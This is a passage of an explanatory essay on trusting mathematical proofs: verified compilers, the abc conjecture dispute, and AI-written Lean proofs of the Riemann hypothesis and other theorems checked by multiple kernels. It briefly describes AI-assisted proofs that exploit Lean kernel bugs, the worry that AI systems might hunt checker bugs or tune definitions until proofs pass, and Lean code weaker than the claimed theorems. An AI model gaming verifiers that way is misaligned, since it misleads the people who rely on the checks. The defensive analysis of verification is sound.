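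The researchers found bugs in CompCert too, but none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler. The wrong output came from parts that the proof did not cover. After about six years of processor time, they could not find a program that the early-2011 development version translated wrongly. One earlier bug closely fits Fetzer's argument. CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the PowerPC processor's format because the proof, though valid, relied on a mathematical model of the processor that left out the size limit. The assembler, a separate program, happened to catch the mistake.

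*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
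| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

These results count against a strong version of the 1979 argument. Probably few people enjoyed reading the CompCert proof or shared it with colleagues, yet the code it covered was much better than code that large communities of programmers had used and corrected for years. The results also support Fetzer's warning that the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the model. Testing can miss bugs, so neither study shows that the verified parts were perfect, and their bug counts may not carry over to verified code that AI systems write.

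A judge who learned only that one of these systems was "verified" would have had little idea where to look for problems. The judge also needed to know which parts the proof covered and what it assumed, which is what Teknis and Marconi were trying to find out about VIPER.

### Logic, wording or commercial trust

MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the controversy as evidence of a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of proof, and there was some disagreement of this kind. After the lawsuit ended, Martyn Thomas, who headed a software company, defended VIPER by arguing that if only formal, machine-checked derivations count as proofs, most of mathematics is unproved. He said the social processes that satisfy mathematicians were good enough for him. De Millo and colleagues had used those same processes as a reason to distrust program proofs.

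But the claim fails even by the looser standard. A proof by cases has to show that the cases cover every possibility, and RSRE had not shown this for its simulations. According to Cohn, VIPER's designers had themselves held the stricter standard before critics applied it, understanding verification to mean complete formal proof in an explicit logic. The ministry made the same distinction in April 1991, three months into the lawsuit, when it issued a standard for safety-critical software stating that a rigorous argument "is not a Formal Proof and is no substitute for it."

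The experts were close to agreement on the logic. Cohn worked under contract to RSRE, so her report that the proof was incomplete went against her client's interest. Brock and Hunt were easier to suspect, since their employer was developing its own verified processor. But Cullyer, who had led the VIPER project and had since left RSRE, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft of their review. The ministry's formal defence in the lawsuit is confidential, so its lawyers may have had an answer that they never published.

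The remaining dispute was mostly about wording. Brock and Hunt would have accepted the statement that engineers had extensively simulated VIPER and informally checked it, and they thought its specification was more thorough than usual. That description was true and might have sold some chips. To customers, "proved" meant that a whole class of design errors was impossible. They had no way to test that themselves, because they could not have worked through seven million inferences and the gate-level designs were proprietary.

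The wording led to a lawsuit because people who knew the limits of the proof were slow to tell the companies that had risked money on it. But the missing proof probably doesn't explain all of Charter's losses. VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses, and many engineers preferred chips whose bugs they already knew.

MacKenzie predicted that as formal proofs became commercially important, companies would go to court over the rules of logic themselves. One such dispute could have been over the law of the excluded middle, which states that every proposition is either true or false and which some mathematicians reject. HOL relied on this law, and nobody in the VIPER dispute objected. None of the bugs in CompCert or the three distributed systems came from a contested rule of logic either.

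## The abc conjecture: experts who cannot agree whether a proof exists

The experts who examined VIPER nearly agreed on what its designers had proved, but mathematicians have argued since 2012 about whether anyone has proved the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University says he has, and a journal published his proof in 2021, but few number theorists outside his circle accept it. The whole argument is public, so nobody needs a secret key or an official's records to check it.

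### What the conjecture says

Let *a* and *b* be positive whole numbers with no common factor, and let *c* be their sum. Let *d* be the product of all the primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, each counted once. Usually *d* is larger than *c*. For 4 + 9 = 13, the primes are 2, 3 and 13, so *d* is 78. But for 3 + 125 = 128, *d* is only 30, because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, which leaves just the primes 2, 3 and 5.

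Such exceptions are rare, but there are infinitely many. The abc conjecture states that for every *ε* greater than 0, only finitely many of them satisfy

*c* > *d*^(1 + *ε*)

The sum 3 + 125 = 128 passes this stricter test when *ε* is 0.4, because 30^1.4 is about 117, but not when *ε* is 0.5, because 30^1.5 is about 164. Checking sums one by one cannot prove the conjecture, because it covers infinitely many of them.

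### From the first papers to publication

In August 2012, Mochizuki released four papers, totaling about 720 pages, that set out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. They rely on his earlier work in anabelian geometry, which studies how much of a geometric object one can reconstruct from a group of symmetries attached to it. That November, O'Neil (2012) wrote in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument becomes a proof only when it convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job.

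Workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford did not produce agreement. In March 2018 Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal later that year, and Jakob Stix, a specialist in anabelian geometry, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then wrote a report saying that the argument breaks down in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, an inequality from which the abc conjecture would follow. Project LANA (2026), a team trying to check the theory by computer, quotes the report's verdict that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy." Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged objects that his theory has to keep apart, and so had criticized a different theory.

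The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them the next year. Fesenko, in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*, defends the choice of journal by arguing that 90 percent of the world's experts in anabelian geometry are based in Japan, so a Japanese journal could easily find qualified referees. Woit (2021), in *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, objected that Mochizuki's colleagues should not have handled the papers, because referees might have feared that rejecting them would hurt their careers. Both points are reasonable, because competent referees were easy to find in Kyoto but independent ones were not.

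Woit wanted the editors to publish whatever argument had convinced them that Scholze and Stix were wrong. Publishing the claimed proof without such an argument did little to change minds. The reference site nLab lists Corollary 3.12 as a conjecture.

Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona disagrees with both sides. Mochizuki's proof compares many versions of arithmetic. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki never properly showed that these versions exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that they cannot exist. Joshi also claims to have filled the gap and completed the proof of abc. Mochizuki has dismissed a series of preprints, apparently Joshi's, comparing them to a chatbot's hallucinations.

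### Whether the copies are the same

Much of the dispute is about when mathematicians may treat several copies of an object as a single object. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified example with two copies of the whole numbers, left and right. Each number *x* on the right is matched with *x*^*N* on the left, so if *N* is 2, the right-hand 3 corresponds to the left-hand 9. The matching preserves multiplication, because (*xy*)² = *x*²*y*², but not addition. On the right, 1 + 1 is 2, which corresponds to 4 on the left, but 1² + 1² is 2.

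Erasing the labels "left" and "right" leads to the contradiction that 3 equals 9. The labels prevent this, but the matching does not yet prove anything.

A link that ignores addition can still preserve some facts. Project LANA's example matches nonzero whole numbers with polynomials whose coefficients are 0, 1 or 2, by pairing each prime number with a polynomial that cannot be factored. The matching does not preserve sums, but it does preserve greatest common divisors, because they depend only on the factors.

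Mochizuki wants to carry over information about size. Let *h* be the logarithm of *x*. The link turns *h* into *Nh*. Suppose one could show, while working entirely on one side, that the two sizes are nearly the same, so that *Nh* is at most *h* + *C* for some fairly small *C*. Then

*h* ≤ *C* / (*N* − 1)

and *h* cannot be large. A bound of this kind on the size of a curve built from *a*, *b* and *c* would prove the abc conjecture.

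Scholze and Stix simplified the theory to several copies of the real number line, which it uses to measure sizes, and compared two routes between the copies. One route leaves a size unchanged, while the other multiplies it by the average of the squares 1², 2², …, ((*ℓ* − 1)/2)², where *ℓ* is a prime number used in the theory. For *ℓ* = 11, that average is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 = 11. The routes can agree only if the inequality allows an error factor of roughly *ℓ*², which makes it too weak to prove abc.

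Project LANA agrees that the routes give different answers, and notes that Mochizuki had said the same about working within a single copy. But in its reading, his proof calculates one size in two ways on the same side of the link, never compares sizes across it, and allows for certain ambiguities that Scholze and Stix left out. The proof then depends on whether the two calculations concern the same quantity.

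| | Mochizuki's published proof | The 2018 objection | Is abc proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki | Valid | Concerns a different theory | Yes |
| Scholze and Stix | Has a severe fault | Valid | No |
| Joshi | Incomplete | Wrong | Yes, with Joshi's papers |
| Project LANA | Has a step the team cannot prove | Does not by itself show a fault | Undecided |

Each side has asked the other for something it has not received. According to Woit, Scholze repeatedly asked for a diagram with particular properties that Mochizuki should be able to produce if the objection is wrong. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) complains that Scholze and Stix have never published their manuscript in a peer-reviewed journal or accepted his offers of further discussion. They also never proved that their simplified theory is equivalent to his,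 and wrote only that they were confident the missing details would not affect their conclusion. That is a fair criticism of a claimed refutation, but even if the refutation fails, Mochizuki still has to show that his own step is valid.

The tone of the argument has made matters worse. In 2021 Mochizuki published a 65-page reply in which he called his critics' claims "meaningless, superficial misunderstandings" without naming Scholze or Stix. Woit thought the reply's first two parts damaged Mochizuki's credibility so much that people would not bother with the technical third part. A mathematician who cannot spare years to study IUT has to decide whom to trust, and siding with Mochizuki means believing that Scholze, a leading expert, made elementary mistakes and refuses to see them.

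Counting the experts on each side doesn't help much, because much of the agreement on both sides comes from a few people's judgment. Mochizuki says that mathematicians have verified the theory "countless times," but many of them work closely with him. He also reports that people who cite Scholze and Stix often do so because the two are "top mathematicians." The number theorist Kiran Kedlaya says in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that widespread belief in Scholze and Stix's report was one reason others stopped studying IUT.

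Mathematicians have also been wrong to reject a proof. One of Woit's readers pointed out that Kurt Heegner published a solution to a well-known problem in 1952, but number theorists did not accept that it was essentially correct until the late 1960s, after two other mathematicians had examined it.

### The attempt to settle it by computer

Project LANA hopes to end the dispute with Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The project started preparing in 2023 but kept its existence secret until March 31, 2026. Its core members come from different parts of the dispute:

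- Fumiharu Kato, the leader, had defended IUT in a Japanese business magazine in 2021.
- Yuichiro Hoshi, Mochizuki's colleague, took part in the 2018 discussions.
- Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz had led a successful check of one of Scholze's own proofs.
- Kiran Kedlaya thought that a miscommunication had made IUT look inconsistent, and considered its status unresolved.

Hoshi spent more than a year explaining the theory to the others. At their first full meeting, in February 2025, they ran into what they came to call the "wall." A year later they could place it exactly, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, where Scholze and Stix had also found fault. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), Mochizuki calculates the same size in two ways and describes the calculations as "tautologically equivalent," but the papers do not clearly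 explain why they are.

In its interim report of July 2026, the team expressed the missing step as an equation between two constructions. It believes abc would follow from this equation, which it calls "not manifestly false" but cannot prove. Many members, but not all, think the published papers do not contain a proof that anyone could formalize. The team has not decided whether the argument has a real gap or whether the team does not understand it well enough.

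The team's failure to prove the step is better evidence against the published proof than another critic's opinion would be. Supporters of IUT had every opportunity to explain the step to the team, which had reasons to hope they would succeed. Nobuo Kawakami, who helped pay for the project, had offered a million dollars in 2023 for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential defect in IUT. He may have been confident in the theory or wanted to see it tested. But the team's failure does not show that the step is false.

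Mochizuki's group is working on its own formalization, which he divides into five stages.

1. Show that Theorem 3.11 implies Corollary 3.12.
2. Prove Theorem 3.11, assuming the results of the first two papers.
3. Prove those results, assuming earlier work.
4. Formalize the earlier work, which dates from 1995 to 2015.
5. Formalize the numerical estimates that lead to abc.

In April 2026 the group was early in the first stage. It had written "skeletal" Lean code for the last part of that stage, which starts from an intermediate statement that Mochizuki calls "Theorem 3.11.5". This statement does not appear in the original papers. Mochizuki said the code needed more detail before he could release it.

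Mochizuki is more interested in Lean as a way to communicate than as a way to verify. He considers the logic of IUT simple and already well checked, and says the difficulty is getting others to see it. By his account, mathematicians will not study the papers until a clear summary convinces them that the theory works, but when he gives them one, they find it inconceivable that such simple logic could prove abc. He then tells them to study the papers. He hopes Lean code will break this cycle, because it records the argument precisely and a computer can check it regardless of anyone's opinion.

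The two groups have described the early results differently. Mochizuki wrote that his code had recorded the logic of the final part "in a nonnegatable fashion." Project LANA, apparently describing the same code, said that it contained many black boxes, meaning parts that are assumed without proof, and that the wall was still there. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because they cannot run the code. Project LANA also decided to withhold its own Lean code, although the introduction to its interim report still refers to a release on July 17.

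Mochizuki predicted in October 2025 that meaningful results would take at least several more years, and noted that Lean users had not yet finished formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An AI model has since finished that work, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it took 11 days. Writing the code may therefore no longer be the main obstacle. But experts already accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while Project LANA believes that nobody has fully written down the disputed step of IUT. An AI system would then have to find the missing argument as well as translate the rest into code.

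### What a formalization would settle

A complete formal proof would settle the abc conjecture for anyone who trusts Lean, even if the code did not define the objects of IUT as Mochizuki intended. The conjecture involves only whole numbers, primes and powers, so a mathematician can read its few lines of Lean and confirm that they state it correctly. If Lean accepts the proof and it contains no unproved assumptions, an odd definition along the way cannot make the conclusion false. It would mean only that the formal proof differs from the published one, and people could then argue about whether Mochizuki had proved abc in 2012.

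Completing only the first stage would settle much less, because it would show only that Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11 as the code states them. Someone could make that step easy by writing a version of Theorem 3.11 that already includes the disputed claim. The dispute would then be over whether that version is true and whether it is the theorem in the paper. Mochizuki says that the first stage, properly understood, shows that the second is what really matters.

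Project LANA found a case where much depends on one definition. Mochizuki says that the output of a procedure is "linked" to its input. If this means only that some structure-preserving match exists between the two, the claim is trivially true, because such a match exists between any two objects of that kind. Formalizing the claim in Lean requires a more precise definition, and supporters and critics could disagree about which one Mochizuki meant. When the project was announced, Topaz said that only human mathematicians can judge whether definitions and statements have been formalized correctly.

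If the attempt stalls, supporters can blame the team's limited understanding. If someone uses Lean to prove that the disputed step is false, supporters can say that the code misrepresents the theory. Mochizuki has already illustrated this problem by imagining people who are convinced that the Pythagorean theorem is *x*² · *y*² = *z*² instead of *x*² + *y*² = *z*². They could use Lean to refute their version and announce that Pythagoras was wrong. He directs this example at Scholze and Stix, but critics could also say that his own code proves something other than what his papers need. Even a refutation that everyone accepted would apply only to this proof, and the abc conjecture could still be true.

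### Two checks that ended doubt

Computer checking has ended doubts about other difficult proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres can fill more than about 74 percent of space. The proof combined some 300 pages of text with very long computer calculations. Twelve referees spent about four years checking it and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005.

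Hales wanted more than 99 percent certainty, so he started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof. He and many collaborators completed it in 2014, mostly in a descendant of the proof assistant that Cohn had used on VIPER. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the Kepler conjecture among the theorems that have formal proofs.

In the other case, the proof was Scholze's own. In 2019 he proved a difficult theorem about a new foundation for topology, but did not fully trust the result. He had worked almost entirely in his head and finished the proof with a hangover, according to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*. In 2020 he asked Lean users to check it, and about a dozen mathematicians joined what they called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They divided the proof into small pieces while Scholze answered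 questions online. By May 2021 Lean had verified the part that worried him most, and the team finished the rest in July 2022. Lean's developers say in their slides that the team made only minor corrections, and that it verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

| | Kepler conjecture | Liquid Tensor Experiment | abc conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the check | The author | The author | The author and, separately, Project LANA |
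| Reason for doubt | Calculations too long for the referees | The author's own uncertainty | Experts reject a central step |
| Agreement on what to check | Yes | Yes | On the conjecture, but not on the disputed step |
| Result | Proof verified | Proof verified | Undecided |

Formalization went differently for Hales and Scholze mainly because they had given arguments that others could break into precise steps. The Liquid Tensor team could code a step without understanding the whole proof, but Project LANA studied IUT for more than a year and still could not work out why the disputed step should be true. Willingness to be checked cannot explain the different results, since Mochizuki also wants a formalization and has answered Project LANA's questions.

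Hales and Scholze also faced much less opposition. Hales's referees already thought he was almost certainly right. Commelin worried that after two years of work on Scholze's theorem, people would say, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it," so he asked Scholze to explain publicly why the check mattered. Neither project tested whether a formal proof can persuade experts who firmly believe the original proof is wrong.

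Kedlaya does not expect Lean alone to do this. He has promised that if Project LANA reaches a positive conclusion about IUT, he will "expend social capital" to bring it to mainstream researchers in the field.

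## Computer-checked proofs written by AI in 2026: what mathematicians accepted and what they still disputed

On November 20, 2026, with the abc conjecture still in dispute, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human had read in full. He had produced its roughly 17 million lines of Lean code with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof.

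Other AI-written Lean proofs had appeared that autumn, including one of Fermat's Last Theorem and one showing that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The arguments that followed were mostly about what the code showed beyond the truth of the theorems, and whether mathematicians should be satisfied with proofs they don't understand.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats each mathematical statement as a type and each proof as an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number." A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the whole expression and compares it with the statement. If a step passes a proof of C to a function that takes a proof of A, the types do not match and Lean rejects the proof.

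Lean's kernel does this. People and AI systems can use any other software to look for a proof, because the kernel should reject their mistakes, provided the kernel itself is correct.

A pass also depends on definitions and axioms. A theorem about prime numbers is worth little if the file defines "prime" incorrectly. Most projects take their definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, has more than 700 contributors and over 100,000 definitions. Lean accepts axioms without proof, and three are standard. An author can add others, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which Lean also records as an axiom. One command lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including added ones and "sorry".

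The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and checking them with a tool called Comparator. Someone first states the theorem, without proving it, in a "challenge" file written in a trusted environment. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof. It then checks that the proved theorem and every definition it uses exactly match the challenge. In its strictest mode, it checks the proof with several kernels written by different authors.

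Even then, the check is reliable only if Lean's logic is consistent, Comparator and its sandbox work, and no bug affects all the kernels at once. The statements in the challenge file also have to mean what people think they mean.

### Four questions about AI-written code

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London responded in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with four questions to answer before trusting such code:

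1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem people care about?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. The faulty version leaves out "positive," and since 0 is a natural number in Lean, 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it. Accidentally making a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement can have a valid proof.

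Such mistakes are hard to spot when the definitions are long. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library to understand what the code states. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thought that by far the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's code proved the theorem. This is reasonable, because an accidental error would probably make such a precise statement false. The proof would be weaker evidence if an AI system had adjusted the definitions until a proof succeeded.

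In some cases the code does not state the paper's theorem. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who heard only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have thought the code proved the conjecture.

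Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He then compiled the code and ran Comparator on it, and Xena reported in September that the proof passed. The code is public, so anyone with similar equipment can repeat the check, including a suspicious judge who might object that Anthropic supplied the computer.

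### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, extended to complex values of *s* where the sum does not converge. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Thousands of published results assume that the conjecture is true.

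According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code Alpöge released filled 175,187 files and had no comments. A four-page note sketched the method and said that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejected the cynical explanation of the timing, but his employer had a financial interest in the claim.

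Andrew Sutherland of MIT began publishing test results the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the status late that evening, and the table arranges it by Buzzard's questions. Nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean are alternatives to Lean's official kernel.

| Question | Check | Result on November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right statement? | Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
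| Does it compile? | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Does it prove the statement? | List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| | Match the statement using con-leche | Match |
| | Match the statement using Comparator | Match, but its kernel runs were unfinished |
| Kernel bug? | Official kernel, file by file | Accepted |
| | Nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| | Con-leche | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
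| | Lean4lean | Accepted, after a rerun of five files that had hit a time limit |

The statement, only a few lines long, is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathlib already contained the statement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen the wording. The code also proves four related theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

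On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct and went through Buzzard's questions one by one. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which finished that day without errors, according to his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

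The declaration may have been made slightly before the checks were complete. It lists the official kernel among those that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that the official kernel was still running on the export the next morning. Comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, had not finished either. The gap was small, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately.

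On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The next day Rubinstein reported that Comparator had matched all five statements and that all six kernels it ran had accepted the proof.

### Why a day was enough

On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Anyone who doubted Alpöge's proof could download the exported version and run a kernel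 on it, but those who wanted to know whether Masullo was right had to wait for the few people able to follow his argument.

The earlier rule for independent checkers explains why several kernels are much more persuasive than one. Suppose a judge initially gives Alpöge's proof a 10 percent chance of being valid and thinks each kernel has a 1 in 20 chance of accepting an invalid proof. A pass from one kernel has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the judge's belief to 69 percent. If the kernels fail independently, passes from three have a combined ratio of 8,000 and raise it to 99.9 percent.

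But the judge may think there is a 1 in 500 chance that some shared fault would make all three kernels accept a false proof. The ratio then drops to about 470 and the judge's belief to 98 percent. Adding more kernels cannot raise the ratio above 500, so looking for shared faults becomes more useful.

One possible shared fault was a mistake in the statement, since every kernel would have checked the same wrong theorem. Experts had vetted Mathlib's version, and volunteers found a further test. They combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than

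*e*^*γ* × *n* × ln(ln *n*)

where *γ* is a constant, about 0.577. A judge who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read this inequality instead, because it doesn't mention the function. Maier reports that the combined result passed a full Comparator run.

The proof and its checks also had Claude in common. Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Anthropic's Claude Code. A judge who fears that Claude might favor its own work should therefore give less weight to some of these passes. The official kernel and nanoda do not have this problem, because Lean's developers wrote the first and a programmer named Chris Bailey wrote the second, and anyone can run the published commands without an AI.

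Mathematicians also had little reason to want this result. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, report that many are deeply unhappy about the recent AI proofs, partly because they fear for the future of their profession. So wishful thinking is a poor explanation for the quick acceptance. But the people who ran the checks already trusted Lean, so the episode provides little evidence about how to persuade someone who does not.

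### A false disproof that fooled two kernels

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Both the official Lean kernel and a second kernel, nanoda, accepted it, although nobody had actually disproved the conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

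In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains the bug. When the kernel processes certain complicated data types, it generates simpler ones to use in their place. Some of the original inputs could disappear during this step, so the kernel never checked that they had the right type. Someone could hide an expression of the wrong type in one of these inputs and prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

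Kumar's proof used an expression that the official kernel never checked. Nanoda did check it, but a week-old version wrongly accepted it because of a bug unrelated to the official kernel's flaw. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official one because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

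This is a serious problem for the calculation above, which multiplies the kernels' chances of failing. Multiplying is right for accidental mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger bugs in both kernels. But anyone who knows of one bug in each kernel can write a single proof that exploits both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug could defeat Comparator too.

Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the trouble goes deeper because Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle builds complicated data types from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that construction happens outside the kernel and cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson also said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that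 a kernel had accepted.

De Moura gave a partial answer two days later. An OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity AI system to search the kernel for more bugs. The system found several, and nanoda caught them all. This shows what nanoda can catch, although nobody had tried to use those bugs to pass off a false theorem.

Lean's developers also wanted a formally verified kernel. Joachim Breitner had Claude write one, called con-leche, together with a proof about it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof shows set theory can represent everything con-leche accepts. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This guards against faults in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes.

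Two weaknesses remain. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which is somewhat circular, and a bug in Lean's compiler could make the running program behave differently from the one described in the proof. To guard against the second, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. For compiler bugs to make both kernels accept an invalid proof, they would then have to occur in two unrelated compilers. Lean began shipping the two kernels in October, about a month before Alpöge's announcement.

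Some people worried that AI systems would look for kernel bugs instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless someone asked it to.

### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The security company Trail of Bits found a different way to produce a false result. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a few lines of Lean next to the blue check marks that normally indicate a finished proof.

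The trick relied on a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Under Lean's logical definition of the function, a piece starting at an extremely high position is empty. The compiled version, which Lean can use for speed, returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used one version to prove that the piece was empty and the other to prove it was not, then derived Fermat's theorem from the contradiction.

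The kernel worked properly throughout. Making Lean trust compiled code requires accepting an additional axiom, and the axiom list for this proof had four entries instead of the usual three. Anyone who relied on the check marks without looking at the list would have missed this warning and been fooled.

The flaw was present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version that Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But it couldn't have helped Alpöge's proof, because that proof's axiom list contained only the three standard entries.

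### Correct theorems with different written arguments

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result in September as a paper with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's paper and code do not contain the same proof.

They explain the problem with a simple example, the claim that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

The claim is true, but their proof of it is bad. They factor the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the left side is 1 and the product is −1. The factor *x* − 1 is also negative whenever *x* is less than 1.

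They then asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean code. It returned a proof based on the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. Lean had confirmed only that the claim was true, so a reader who saw the written proof beside the words "verified in Lean" would have believed a bad argument.

One mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work involves an operation that recovers a function from its rate of change in a fixed direction. The paper states a bound on the result and its first *m* derivatives that uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it is weaker.

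The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both break the function into waves of frequency *k*. If the function has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave is at most about |*k*|^−(*m* + 4). Reversing the rate of change can multiply this by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by |*k*|^*m*, which leaves |*k*|^−3. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *R* grows like *R*, so together they contribute about *R* × *R*^−3 = *R*^−2. Summing over all *R* gives a finite total, as the paper requires. The Lean code uses a looser estimate that needs one more derivative.

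Here the written argument appears to be right, and the mismatch is harmless. In a second example, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different methods, and the Lean bound does not imply the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues argue that people still have to review OpenAI's written proof like any other paper, even though the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. They do not say that the written proof is wrong.

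They also argue that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose and so guarantee a faithful translation. Their argument is about all possible texts, so someone can still carefully compare one paper with its code.

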